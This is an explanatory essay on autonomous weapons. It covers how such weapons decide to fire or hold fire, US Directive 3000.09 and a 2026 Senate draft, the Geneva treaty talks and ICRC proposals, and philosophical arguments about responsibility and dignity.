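# Autonomous weapons and the question of whether a weapon may decide to fire or to hold fire

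## What it means for a weapon to decide

An autonomous weapon is a weapon that, once a person has activated it, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. An engagement is an attack, from the choice of the target to the weapon's effect. Some autonomous weapons are old and simple. States agreed limits on naval contact mines in 1907, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, counts mines set off by their victims as rudimentary autonomous weapons. Armed forces also use automatic guns that defend ships against missiles, launchers that protect tanks from rockets, and certain loitering munitions, which are armed drones that circle over an area until a target appears. Most autonomous weapons in use attack objects rather than people, in places without civilians, and an operator usually supervises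 them. According to the ICRC, these limits are loosening as militaries use artificial intelligence in targeting and widen the range of targets.

Public debate mostly concerns whether a weapon may decide to fire. People less often ask whether it may decide to hold fire, which means not starting an engagement it could carry out, or stopping one it could complete. A designer can give a weapon either power without the other.

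### The steps of an engagement

Soldiers call the sequence from finding a target to striking it the kill chain. A person or a machine can decide what happens at each step, for example after an unknown object appears on the radar of a crew guarding an airfield with interceptor missiles.

| Step | What happens | A person decides | A machine decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | A sensor registers the object | An operator notices the blip | Software separates it from birds and rain |
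| Identify | The blip gets a label: airliner, drone, missile | An operator judges its speed, height and radio replies | Software compares the readings with stored descriptions |
| Select | The object becomes a target | An operator marks it | Software marks whatever fits |
| Authorise | The shot receives permission | A commander approves this shot | Software checks conditions that a commander set earlier |
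| Release | The interceptor leaves the launcher | An operator presses the button | Software picks the moment |
| Guide | The interceptor steers to the target | An operator steers it | Its own seeker homes in |
| Abort | The engagement ends before the strike | An operator calls it off | The interceptor breaks off when its sensors no longer find a match |

Authorisation is distinct because a commander can give it before any target exists. In air defence, for example, the status "weapons free" lets crews fire at anything they have not identified as friendly. The American Mind's *Machines Under Command* argues that commanders could govern autonomous weapons through the same statuses, and points out that a wrong setting already causes civilian deaths with human crews. The permission is comparable in both cases, but a human crew still looks at each object before firing, whereas an autonomous weapon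 fires at whatever fits its stored description. A chapter of *Understanding Cyber Conflict* on advance authority in nuclear and cyber war explains that political leaders who grant it give up knowing exactly when or how the military action they approve will happen.

An abort leaves the operator the least time to act. It is impossible with a bullet, and with an interceptor the operator has to learn of the mistake while the interceptor is still in flight and can still receive commands.

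Machines can perform several of these steps without making the whole weapon autonomous. In *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, Annett and Giordano (2025) call it a misconception that autonomy in particular functions carries over to the system as a whole. Similarly, the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon excludes a missile that navigates by itself or locks on to a target that a person has already defined.

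### "Decide" without a mind

The ICRC objects to the word "decision" for what these weapons do. In its view, a human always decides to launch the weapon and carry out the attack, and remains accountable for it. Even if that is right about responsibility, we still need a word for the difference between a rifle and a mine. A soldier aims a rifle at a particular person or object, but a soldier who lays a mine does not know who will step on it, when, or whether anyone will. Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020), in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, treat this as the core problem. The environment triggers an autonomous weapon, so the user does not know or choose the specific target, time or place of the strike.

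A weapon decides, in this sense, when the last human action leaves open whether it will attack a given object and its own sensing settles the matter. Its sensors may measure heat, light, movement, shape, speed, weight, sound or radio signals. The weapon compares the readings with a target profile, a general description such as the infrared signature and speed of a type of military vehicle, and strikes if they match. Artificial intelligence can make this comparison, but so can the pressure plate of a mine. A weapon has decided if, under the same human order, it would fire at one object and not at another because of what it sensed.

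None of this requires understanding or intention. The encyclopedia entry *Warfare* (2026) sets aside the case of a machine with something like moral agency, able to debate the merits of its own actions, as hypothetical. Present weapons are tools, although the operator, who once aimed and pulled a trigger, may now only switch a device on. *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* (Wood, 2025) describes a "will-extending" use of autonomous systems, in which they carry out a person's purpose beyond that person's own reach and the person remains responsible.

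### Starting and stopping

A pistol can neither start an engagement nor stop one. It fires when someone pulls the trigger, whatever stands in front of it.

A contact mine can start an engagement but has no means of stopping it. The years it may lie undisturbed do not count as holding fire, because there is no engagement to call off until something touches the mine. The mine then explodes, whether a tank or a school bus has touched it.

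Nuclear warheads have the reverse arrangement, in which the weapon can stop but not start. The political scientist Peter Feaver described it in his 2017 testimony to a US Senate committee, *On the Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons*. American warheads carry sensing devices that block detonation unless the warhead has gone through the exact sequence of physical effects, such as spin and change in altitude, that belongs to its intended use. These devices cannot launch anything and can only prevent an explosion, for instance when somebody accidentally drops the bomb. Some nuclear weapons also had a code lock. Unlike the sensors, the lock opens for whoever has the code, so people hold the power to stop the weapon and the hardware enforces their choice.

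A weapon that can decide both to fire and to hold fire would be, for example, a drone that searches a valley for tanks and dives on any vehicle that fits its target profile, but turns away if its camera detects a person on foot beside the vehicle. No operator chooses the target or calls off the dive.

A veto is the power to stop an engagement that someone or something else has proposed or ordered. An operator who watches an automatic gun and can switch it off has a veto over a machine. A machine could also have a veto over a person. If a rifle locked its trigger whenever its sight recognised a friendly uniform, the soldier would still initiate every shot, but the rifle would block some of them.

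### Autonomous, semi-autonomous and the loop

The usual vocabulary developed around the decision to start firing. DiNapoli (2026) explains in *The End of the Loop* that "the loop" is a general name for a decision-making process, and the preposition before it shows where the person stands in relation to that process. With a human in the loop, the weapon fires only after a person approves. With a human on the loop, the weapon fires unless a person stops it. With the human out of the loop, the weapon selects and engages targets on its own, and nobody supervises the individual shot.

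Official American terms divide the same weapons according to who selects the target. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that sets US policy on these weapons, defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one that engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches semi-autonomous weapons to "in the loop", supervised autonomous weapons to "on the loop" and full autonomy to "out of the loop". A weapon that can select and engage targets without further input is autonomous even while an operator stands ready to override it. The definitions do not depend on technical sophistication, so an advanced missile that homes on a target chosen by a person is semi-autonomous, while a crude automatic gun may be fully autonomous.

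The hard cases concern what counts as a "group". A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific target group, but a model of tank does not. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2021) describes munitions that release several smaller ones over a cluster of vehicles, each of which then finds and attacks its own vehicle. A person chose the cluster, though not the individual vehicles, so the weapon fits the semi-autonomous definition. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a less clear case, in which a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that scouts spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to seek cover. If the drones then hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, it is unclear whether the original human selection still covers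 those tanks.

The line between "on" and "out of" the loop is also unclear. *Warfare* gives the example of a sentry gun that engages any moving object in an area. A commander can switch it off, but the entry still places it out of the loop, because it selects and engages targets by itself and a person can hardly monitor and react at its speed. The entry also uses "semi-autonomous" for on-the-loop systems, which the Pentagon would call autonomous. Classification also depends on how a military chooses to run a weapon. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, but according to a 2023 interview with its chief executive, cited by Just Security, the operator makes the final call to engage or abort, which puts the operator in the loop. The American definitions may change, because a presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to rewrite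 the directive, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

These terms don't account for a weapon's ability to hold fire when ordered to shoot. A weapon that fires only at targets a person has selected is semi-autonomous with a human in the loop, whether it always fires when ordered or sometimes holds fire.

### Two errors, and the always/never demand

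A wrong engagement is an attack on something nobody should have attacked, such as a civilian or a friendly aircraft. A missed engagement is a failure to attack something the defenders needed to attack, such as an incoming missile. With a given sensor, reducing one error tends to increase the other. If the airfield's software fires only on a near-perfect match, it will fire on fewer airliners but let more missiles through. Accepting a looser match has the opposite effect.

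The Department of Defense uses a narrower term, "unintended engagement", for force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. If a commander deliberately ordered the bombing of a refugee column, the engagement would be wrong but not unintended. The department's directive calls for reducing the probability and consequences of unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still accomplishing the mission. It specifies that this does not mean the lowest possible risk, which a weapon could achieve by never engaging.

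Giving a weapon the power to start an engagement can prevent a missed one, because the weapon may catch a missile that a tired operator overlooked, but it can also cause a mistaken one. Giving it the power to stop an engagement has the opposite effects. The weapon may spare an airliner that the crew has mistaken for a bomber, or it may mistake a bomber for an airliner and let it pass.

Nuclear planners have lived with a similar tension for decades. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* credits Feaver with naming it "always/never", meaning that the weapons should always launch when a legitimate authority orders it and never without a legal order. The "always" half serves deterrence. Feaver told the senators that an enemy who believed a surprise attack could make the arsenal unusable would have a strong incentive to strike first in a crisis. The "never" half exists because even one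 accidental or unauthorised detonation could set off an escalation that threatens civilisation. Measures that serve one half can undermine the other. Giving lower commanders launch authority, for example, makes the arsenal harder to paralyse but raises the chance that someone uses a weapon without permission or in confusion. Feaver saw no single best balance and said leaders must keep adjusting it. He added that engineers could long ago have removed people from the launch sequence, but that every generation of strategic leaders had thought this foolhardy because people can reduce risks as well as create them.

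A weapon can meet the always/never demand by following its orders and still commit one of the two errors, which depend on what it ought to have attacked. For example, a missile that launches on a properly authenticated but mistaken order fully meets the demand but carries out a wrong engagement.

### The legal rules and the two cases

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, has a rule of distinction that allows attacks only on combatants and military objectives, and forbids attacks on civilians, civilian objects and soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack when the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The rule of precautions in attack requires the attacker to do everything feasible to verify the target and limit civilian harm. It includes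 a duty to hold fire, which requires the attacker to do everything feasible to cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive.

These duties fall on people. The ICRC concludes that whoever activates an autonomous weapon must judge beforehand whether every strike it might make would be lawful, across the whole area and time in which it is active. That judgement is easier when the target is a warship, which stays a military objective, than when it is a civilian truck that soldiers have borrowed for a morning or a soldier who may surrender within seconds. None of the three rules requires anyone to attack, so they concern wrongly firing far more than failing to fire.

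Some people hold that a weapon should carry out human decisions and never make its own. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (Filler, 2026) raises the worry that delegating the choice to kill risks an abdication of responsibility. People on this side also argue that a weapon able to refuse may fail the troops who depend on it. Others answer that people under stress shoot the wrong target, fail to shoot in time, or approve whatever a machine proposes. Gordon Johnson of the US Joint Forces Command, whom *Warfare* quotes, said of such machines in 2005: "They're not afraid. They don't forget their orders." A 2018 US government paper, cited by the Congressional Research Service, held that automated functions can let weapons strike military objectives more accurately and with less risk to civilians. Filler also presents a moral argument for this side, that a commander who turns down AI that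 could reasonably have reduced civilian harm or protected friendly forces may also end up with dirty hands.

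## What military directives, draft laws and treaty talks require

Apart from older agreements on mines, no treaty sets rules specifically for autonomous weapons. The United States has had a written policy since November 2012, when Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, signed Directive 3000.09. The Department of Defense made administrative changes to the directive in 2017 and replaced it in January 2023 with *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which covers the design, purchase, testing and use of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. It does not cover cyber weapons, unarmed vehicles, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by hand, or mines.

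### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive's central clause requires a design that lets commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate". An August 2018 US government paper, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, describes the word as flexible because the right level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon.

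According to the Research Service, the judgment covers decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and does not require manual control. It need not come at the moment of firing. Suppose a commander studies a stretch of sea, concludes that only enemy warships are sailing there, and launches a missile that will search for one. That could satisfy the clause, even though nobody has chosen the specific ship.

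Other clauses support this judgment without requiring anyone to approve individual shots. Anyone who authorises, directs or operates the weapon must do so with appropriate care and follow the law of war, the weapon's safety rules and the rules of engagement, which are orders on when, where and against whom a force may use its weapons. The controls must be easy for trained operators to understand. The display must show the weapon's state and make clear which actions are the operator's and which the system will perform. Operators also need clear procedures for switching the system's functions on and off.

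Under the directive's definition, even a semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the ones the operator has selected, and choose when to fire, as long as the operator keeps control over which targets it engages. The definition also includes missiles that lock on to a target after launch, provided that crews follow procedures that maximise the chance that only the intended target is in the seeker's view when it switches on. Whether such a missile hits the target the crew chose depends on how well the crew predicted what the seeker would find.

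### When the weapon itself must stop

One clause requires the weapon, after launch, to complete its engagements within a time period, an area and other constraints that match what the commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or obtain more input from the operator before continuing.

Suppose a commander sends a loitering munition to search a valley for enemy tanks and allows it thirty minutes. If it finds a tank in the thirty-first minute, the directive requires it to break off or get a new decision from the operator. If jamming has cut the radio link, it can only break off. It would have attacked the same tank two minutes earlier, so whether it attacks depends on its own clock.

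However, the duty covers only limits that match human intentions, such as time, place and the conditions of the operation. It doesn't require a weapon to break off an attack when its software assesses that a target may be unlawful, unless somebody has made that one of the limits.

The 2023 text made this duty wider than it had been in 2012, while it softened the promise about testing.

| Subject | 2012 text, as amended in 2017 | 2023 text |
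|---|---|---|
| What testing, training and doctrine must achieve | "Ensure" that the weapon works as anticipated | "Provide sufficient confidence" that it does |
| Limits on an engagement | A period of time | A period, an area and other relevant constraints |
| If the weapon cannot keep to them | Terminate, or seek operator input before continuing | Terminate, or obtain operator input before continuing |
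| Supervised defensive weapons exempt from senior review | Those protecting crewed bases and vehicles, if they do not select humans as targets | Those protecting bases, crewed vehicles or deployed uncrewed vehicles, if they select only materiel targets |

No programme of tests can ensure that a weapon will behave as expected against an enemy trying to fool it, so the old wording set a standard that no one could meet. The new wording instead requires a judgment about evidence. Elsewhere the directive ties the standard of testing to the possible consequences of an unintended engagement, which implies that a weapon that can sink a ship needs stronger evidence than one that can jam a radar. But the directive gives no figure for either, so the officials who approve the weapon have to decide how much confidence is enough.

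People must also be able to stop some weapons. The directive defines an operator-supervised autonomous weapon as one whose operators can intervene and end engagements before unacceptable damage occurs, including when the weapon fails. Under the department's ethical principles, it must also be possible to disengage or deactivate a deployed weapon that contains artificial intelligence if it shows unintended behaviour. The principles do not specify whether a person or the system itself does this. That matters for a munition flying beyond radio range, which only its own software could stop.

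### Senior review and its exemptions

The directive controls autonomous weapons mainly through approvals. Before formal development, a weapon needs the consent of the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. It needs consent again before the forces receive it, but the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment then replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. These officials check, among other things, that the design allows appropriate human judgment, that the weapon stops or seeks operator input when it reaches its limits, and that the plan for its use accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. At the second stage they also check that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. A modified weapon goes through the process again if its algorithms,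 missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures have changed substantially.

Several classes of weapon are exempt from this review and follow only the ordinary procedures. They include semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode, and supervised weapons that select objects such as incoming missiles as targets to defend bases, ships and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks. In 2023 the department added an exemption for supervised weapons that protect its uncrewed vehicles and vessels. Autonomous weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force to equipment, as some electronic attacks do, are also exempt.

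An autonomous gun that selects people as targets needs senior approval, even if it guards a base with an operator watching, but neither version of the directive forbids it. Under the older version, if an uncrewed vehicle lost communications, its semi-autonomous weapons were not allowed to select and engage targets that an authorised operator had not already chosen. The 2023 exemption omits this rule and instead excludes any weapon with an intended autonomous mode, so a drone designed to choose its own targets when the link fails needs senior approval.

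The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. According to the Congressional Research Service, a provision of the defence act for fiscal year 2026 requires the department to notify Congress of every waiver. An earlier act, it says, also requires yearly reports through 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons the department approves and deploys. The January 2023 version of the directive was still the latest when the Research Service updated its account in March 2026, but the presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered a rewrite. The secretary must notify the defence committees of any change to the directive within 30 days and explain it.

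### A rule stricter than the directive

The directive departs twice from the principle that a weapon should only carry out human decisions. It permits a weapon to select its target once the right officials have approved the design, and it requires a weapon to stop, without a new order, when it reaches its limits. A defender of the principle could reply that a munition that turns back after thirty minutes still carries out the commander's decision, because the commander set that limit. This reply is persuasive for a time limit but less so for a limit the weapon has to interpret, such as an order not to attack near civilians, because the commander chooses the rule but the weapon's sensors determine whether it applies.

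Senior officers have endorsed the part of the principle about firing. General Paul Selva, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told senators in 2017 that he did not think it reasonable to put robots in charge of whether to take a human life. His objection was to machines that kill, so it gives no reason to forbid a machine from holding fire. A supplier can also be stricter than the Pentagon. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* describes the dispute that arose when the AI company Anthropic refused to license its models for fully autonomous lethal weapons.

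### Weapons free, weapons tight, weapons hold

Air defenders have long had a way to decide in advance how much freedom a crew has to fire. A commander assigns one of three weapons control statuses to a unit or a region of airspace:

- Weapons free: crews may fire at any aircraft that they have not positively identified as friendly.
- Weapons tight: crews may fire only at aircraft that they have positively identified as hostile.
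- Weapons hold: crews may fire only in self-defence or on a formal order.

Weapons free and weapons tight differ in how a crew treats an aircraft that nobody can identify. Under weapons free the crew may shoot it down, which makes them less likely to miss an enemy but more likely to hit the wrong aircraft, while under weapons tight they must let it pass until they have more information. A commander who expects a massed missile attack and has kept friendly aircraft away might choose weapons free. A commander whose own bombers are returning through the same airspace would choose weapons tight or weapons hold.

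A lieutenant under a weapons-free order may still wait for another radar sweep because something about the track looks odd. An autonomous launcher would wait only if engineers had given it a rule for waiting, so they would have to write both the default and its exceptions in a form that software can apply.

American doctrine has separate orders for stopping. Under "cease engagement", a unit halts the firing sequence against one target, but missiles already in flight continue. "Hold fire" is an emergency order to stop shooting and, if missiles in flight can receive a command or destroy themselves, to keep them from reaching the target. "Weapons hold", despite the similar name, sets the strictest condition for the next shot and doesn't recall missiles already fired.

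### Two attempts to define the standard

The word "appropriate" in the directive gives little help to soldiers using autonomous weapons. *A Human-Centric Framework* (Deveraux, 2026), a US Army War College monograph, argues that the directive explains how to get a weapon approved but not what a commander must do before launching one. Deveraux thinks the debate has focused on the last moments of a strike, after somebody has activated the weapon. In his view, describing a human as in, on or out of the loop makes this worse, because the description depends on where the loop is said to start. People design the weapon, give it a mission and decide when and where to use it, so he considers them always in control.

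Deveraux proposes a definition of human judgment that covers the whole engagement process and rests on four pillars, including certification and authority. Certification would require special training and a formal qualification for people who plan for or use autonomous weapons. One organisation, perhaps the Army's centre for artillery or for aviation, would be responsible for the subject. Under the authority pillar, a commander could release the weapon after a trained staff had planned a lawful engagement, much as commanders release other destructive munitions. Deveraux holds that this planning supplies the appropriate judgment, and he warns against reserving the decision for needlessly high ranks.

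"Restrictions" would limit the kinds of targets and situations. Most would come from a checklist for each mission, since Deveraux thinks sweeping bans would make the weapons hard to use. "Accountability" would require investigations of unintended engagements and a system for sharing the lessons, possibly with a database like the one the department keeps for aviation accidents.

Deveraux applies the framework to hunting important targets, protecting forces against missiles and denying ground to an enemy. His historical cases, which include mines, show that the American military has let machines make part of the decision to kill before. Mines also expose a weakness in the claim that people are always in control, because the people who design and place a contact mine don't choose what sets it off, even if it is a bus. A careful plan can become wrong within an hour of launch because a school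 has reopened or enemy soldiers have begun to surrender. In that case, the framework still depends on the directive's duty to stop and on a commander having foreseen the change well enough to set a limit that covers it.

The Senate Armed Services Committee chose to specify features of the weapon. On June 10, 2026 it finished its draft of the yearly defence policy act for fiscal year 2027. Arms Control Today reports that the draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and then lists what systems must provide:

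- supervision by human operators, and enough monitoring data for them to do it;
- a way to intervene or terminate;
- fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control;
- records of the data and logic behind target selection;
- compliance with international law, the rules of engagement and the department's own policy.

After a mistaken engagement, investigators could use the records to see which readings led the weapon to its target. The draft would also create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Records of near misses are useful because a weapon that almost fires on an airliner leaves no wreckage to investigate. The draft would also write the directive's review process into law, so the Pentagon could not drop the process by changing its own policy.

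The committee still largely endorsed the Pentagon's adoption of autonomous weapons and urged the department to "maximize uses" of the new technologies. The draft assigns the Pentagon's operational test office to ensure that weapons work as anticipated, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funds by two thirds, so it is unclear who would do all the checking.

The committee's one categorical prohibition would bar the use of autonomy and AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. As quoted in Arms Control Today, the ban would not cover devices that prevent a detonation, such as the sensors that already keep a dropped bomb from exploding. It would also allow AI to be used to help choose nuclear targets, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had tried to forbid in a separate bill.

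Most of the text came from a bill by Democratic senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the Republican majority accepted it into the committee's draft. It was still a committee draft as of the July/August issue of Arms Control Today. Such a draft has no legal force until Congress passes it and the president signs it.

### Human control in the Geneva drafts

International talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that has 128 member states and restricts particular kinds of weapons through its protocols. The members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. A Group of Governmental Experts has discussed autonomous weapons since 2017. From 2024 to 2026 it worked on the "elements of an instrument", meaning the possible contents of an agreement whose legal form had not been decided.

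The group's December 2025 draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), describes lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) as weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon still counts if an operator set the parameters of its targets beforehand. Without this provision, a manufacturer could argue that every weapon with a programmed target profile is under human direction.

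At a meeting on September 4, 2026, the group's chair, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, explained how the members had understood a later version of this description. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, he said that whether a system fits it depends on what the system can do, not on what its makers intended. He also said that a formation is a specific group if the attacking personnel have identified it themselves, but that a weapon is autonomous if they give it only a class of targets and it determines which objects to attack. American policy makes nearly the same distinction.

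On human involvement, the December draft calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" to keep the use and effects of these weapons within international law. It lists measures that states should take:

- a human must assess the legal obligations, within a responsible chain of command;
- those in charge must be able to anticipate and control the effects, for instance by limiting the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of engagements;
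- the system must not significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention, for example by learning during the mission;
- states should be able to deactivate the weapon in time, or build in a mechanism by which it destroys, deactivates or neutralises itself, or do both;
- the weapon should operate within a defined perimeter and against military objects.

The measure on deactivation is the draft's closest equivalent to the American duty to stop. It is looser in one respect, because a state could meet it with a weapon that nobody can recall, so long as the weapon shuts itself down. Deactivation also differs from calling off a single attack, since a munition that disables itself after two hours can still strike a truck in the first hour. The draft does explicitly accept that a weapon may stop itself, and no clause forbids a weapon to hold fire.

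States disagreed about when a person has to be involved. In 2025 the chair asked them whether the law always requires direct control or oversight during selection and engagement, or whether people can exercise control more indirectly, for instance beforehand (Reaching Critical Will, *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*). The phrase "context-appropriate" allows either answer. In January 2026 the chair explained that the phrase had moved from the part that restates existing law to the part on duties specific to autonomous weapons (*CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*).

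*Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, the British Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy on military AI, called for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. That could mean live supervision or control through operating parameters that people set in advance. Like the United States, Britain rejects weapons used without any human judgment, but it does not insist that a person approve each shot.

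Turkey accepted the Geneva text only on a narrow reading. According to the same United Nations transcript, its delegate said that the references to human judgment and control create no legal standard beyond existing humanitarian law and do not require constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use. In Turkey's understanding, a weapon may perform autonomous functions, including self-protection, within parameters that a person has authorised. The delegate added that the group's work should not become a step towards a binding treaty.

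The experts adopted their report that night, which later accounts date to September 4 or the early hours of September 5. In *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch, which wants a treaty, welcomed the report's affirmation that compliance with international law requires human control and judgment. But it blamed Russia, the United States and others for weakening the text. The final version no longer covers international law in general, only humanitarian law. It also drops the references to design and development, the ethical considerations, and the requirements that weapons be predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable.

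If people need not supervise each engagement, control over an autonomous weapon depends mostly on their judgment and planning before launch. They can't judge well what the weapon will do if its behaviour is hard to predict. The remaining protection is humanitarian law, which prohibits attacks whose effects the attacker cannot limit as the law requires.

### The Red Cross position

The International Committee of the Red Cross accepts that some autonomous weapons may be lawful. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), written in August for the group's last session, it called the July draft report a sufficient basis for negotiations but proposed two additions.

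The first would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, meaning any that are triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, or whose target profile represents a person. The wording closely resembles the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 treaty against those mines. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not create a serious risk of unlawful attacks on civilians and on wounded or surrendering soldiers. It also fears that police forces would adopt them, and that armed groups and criminals would acquire or modify them.

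The second addition would allow the remaining autonomous weapons to target only "military objectives by nature", such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships. This would rule out targets such as a civilian bus carrying troops, which may be a protected civilian object again by the time the weapon strikes.

Both proposals limit the power to start an attack. The ban would not obviously cover a drone that recognised people only in order to turn away from them, because people would not be its targets. So the ICRC's position is stricter about firing than American policy, but it includes no general objection to a weapon that holds fire.

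### The conference of November 2026

The members of the convention met in Geneva from November 16 to decide whether to negotiate a treaty. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, had called for binding rules, including bans on autonomous weapons that target people and on systems that humans cannot adequately understand, predict or control. Edwards (2026) quotes him in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*, a Newsweek report on the opening day. The report also cites the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, which counted 130 countries in favor of a binding instrument and only about a dozen against.

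Other counts are lower because they measure something narrower. In September, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of moving to negotiations, of which 70 were members of the convention and could vote. During the November conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, according to the legal news service Jurist. Support was broad by any of these counts, but under the consensus rule a majority could not force a negotiation.

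Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. Supporters argued that states had not written the existing laws of war with automated targeting in mind. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia held that humanitarian law already governs these weapons, and cited an earlier paper in which it had asked for a balance between humanitarian concerns and states' defence interests. It also raised procedural objections. Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reports that a dispute over observers' rights disrupted the first day.

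The rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions already bind whoever launches an autonomous weapon, which supports the claim that existing law suffices. But those rules do not settle how long the weapon may search, whether anyone must be able to recall it, or what records it must keep. Voluntary norms could fill those gaps for states that choose to follow them. A treaty would be binding, but only on the states that joined it, and opponents of a treaty include countries with large arsenals.

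*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal weakened over the week. The account favours the treaty's supporters and relies partly on reports from closed meetings, but it follows the changes in wording closely. Early in the week, a clear majority backed a plan to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, the text included alternatives to "negotiate" and "protocol". On Friday, delegates discussed a "framework protocol" that would mostly specify and codify existing law. During the night, this became an instrument with both binding and non-binding elements.

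At about two in the morning on Saturday, the text still contained a mandate to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both expressions. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions" was gone.

The conference gave the expert group a mandate for 2027 and 2028 to draw up an instrument by consensus. The group will draft the provisions first and then recommend either a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. Switzerland, whose ambassador Julien Thöni presided, called the compromise a significant step forward after more than ten years of discussion. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules and repeated its call for "meaningful human control". Many states and campaigners also support that standard, which would require people to understand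 a weapon, direct it and be able to stop it.

The mandate commits states to drafting, which earlier rounds of discussion had put off. But the United States and Russia can still block a binding protocol, and Løvold concludes that states that want one will have to pursue it outside the convention.

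## Arguments over whether a weapon may choose to fire

Many of the arguments that divide states in Geneva are older than the expert group that drafted the text there. Philosophers and lawyers developed most of them between 2007 and 2016, often with future machines in mind. These arguments concern a weapon's power to fire rather than its power to hold fire.

### Responsibility

In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow imagines an aircraft, directed by artificial intelligence, that deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who have clearly shown that they want to surrender. If a pilot did this, a court could try the pilot for a war crime. Sparrow finds nobody who could fairly take the pilot's place. His argument runs roughly as follows:

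1. People may wage war only if someone can fairly answer for the deaths it causes.
2. The designers cannot fairly answer for a death if they warned the buyer that the machine might choose badly.
3. The commander cannot, because the machine chose the target and the commander could neither control nor predict the choice.
4. The machine cannot, because nothing anyone does to a machine counts as punishment.
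5. So nobody may use such machines in war.

Most replies dispute the claim about the commander. Someone who releases a weapon chooses to take a risk, and we often blame people for the risks they take. Suppose an officer sends a munition that cannot recognise a white flag into a valley where enemy soldiers are surrendering. It is fair to blame the officer, even though he or she picked no particular victim. Under the ICRC's rule, whoever activates the weapon must judge beforehand whether every strike would be lawful, which gives investigators a standard for that blame.

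Heller, a professor of international law, holds like the ICRC that people make the decision to kill. In *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, he identifies them as the people who determined what kinds of individuals and objects the weapon attacks, and he adds that even Sparrow admits this. He thinks critics greatly overstate the gaps in accountability. However, a passage he quotes in support accepts that such a weapon may behave in ways that nobody could have foreseen. This case troubles Sparrow because it may be unfair to blame the commander for the deaths, even though we can trace them back to the commander's order.

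Sparrow's opening premise is too demanding, though. Human soldiers also kill the wrong people without anyone being culpable, as when a sentry makes a reasonable mistake in the dark, yet few people conclude that armies may not use sentries. The argument therefore rules out only those autonomous weapons whose users cannot predict what they will attack well enough to answer for it. A commander who launched such a weapon could truthfully plead ignorance after every mistake.

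### Dignity

Other critics would object even if the weapon never made a mistake. In *On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2012), the philosopher Peter Asaro starts from the rights to life and due process. These rights may be overridden only under narrow conditions, and he thinks only human judgment can determine whether the conditions hold in each case. He concludes that individuals and states have a duty not to let a machine start using lethal force without that judgment.

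Christof Heyns, a former UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, objected that a machine "cannot do justice to the gravity of the decision" to kill, in a passage quoted by Heller. Heyns wanted a human to decide afresh each time whether to use force. Sparrow had taken a similar position by 2016, when he wrote that autonomous weapons are wrong in themselves to the extent that they violate respect for the enemy's humanity.

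The shared argument is that killing a person respects their dignity only if someone has considered whether that person must die. When an autonomous weapon fires because sensor readings match a target profile, no one has considered this. Killing people this way therefore wrongs them, even when they are lawful targets and no soldier would have spared them.

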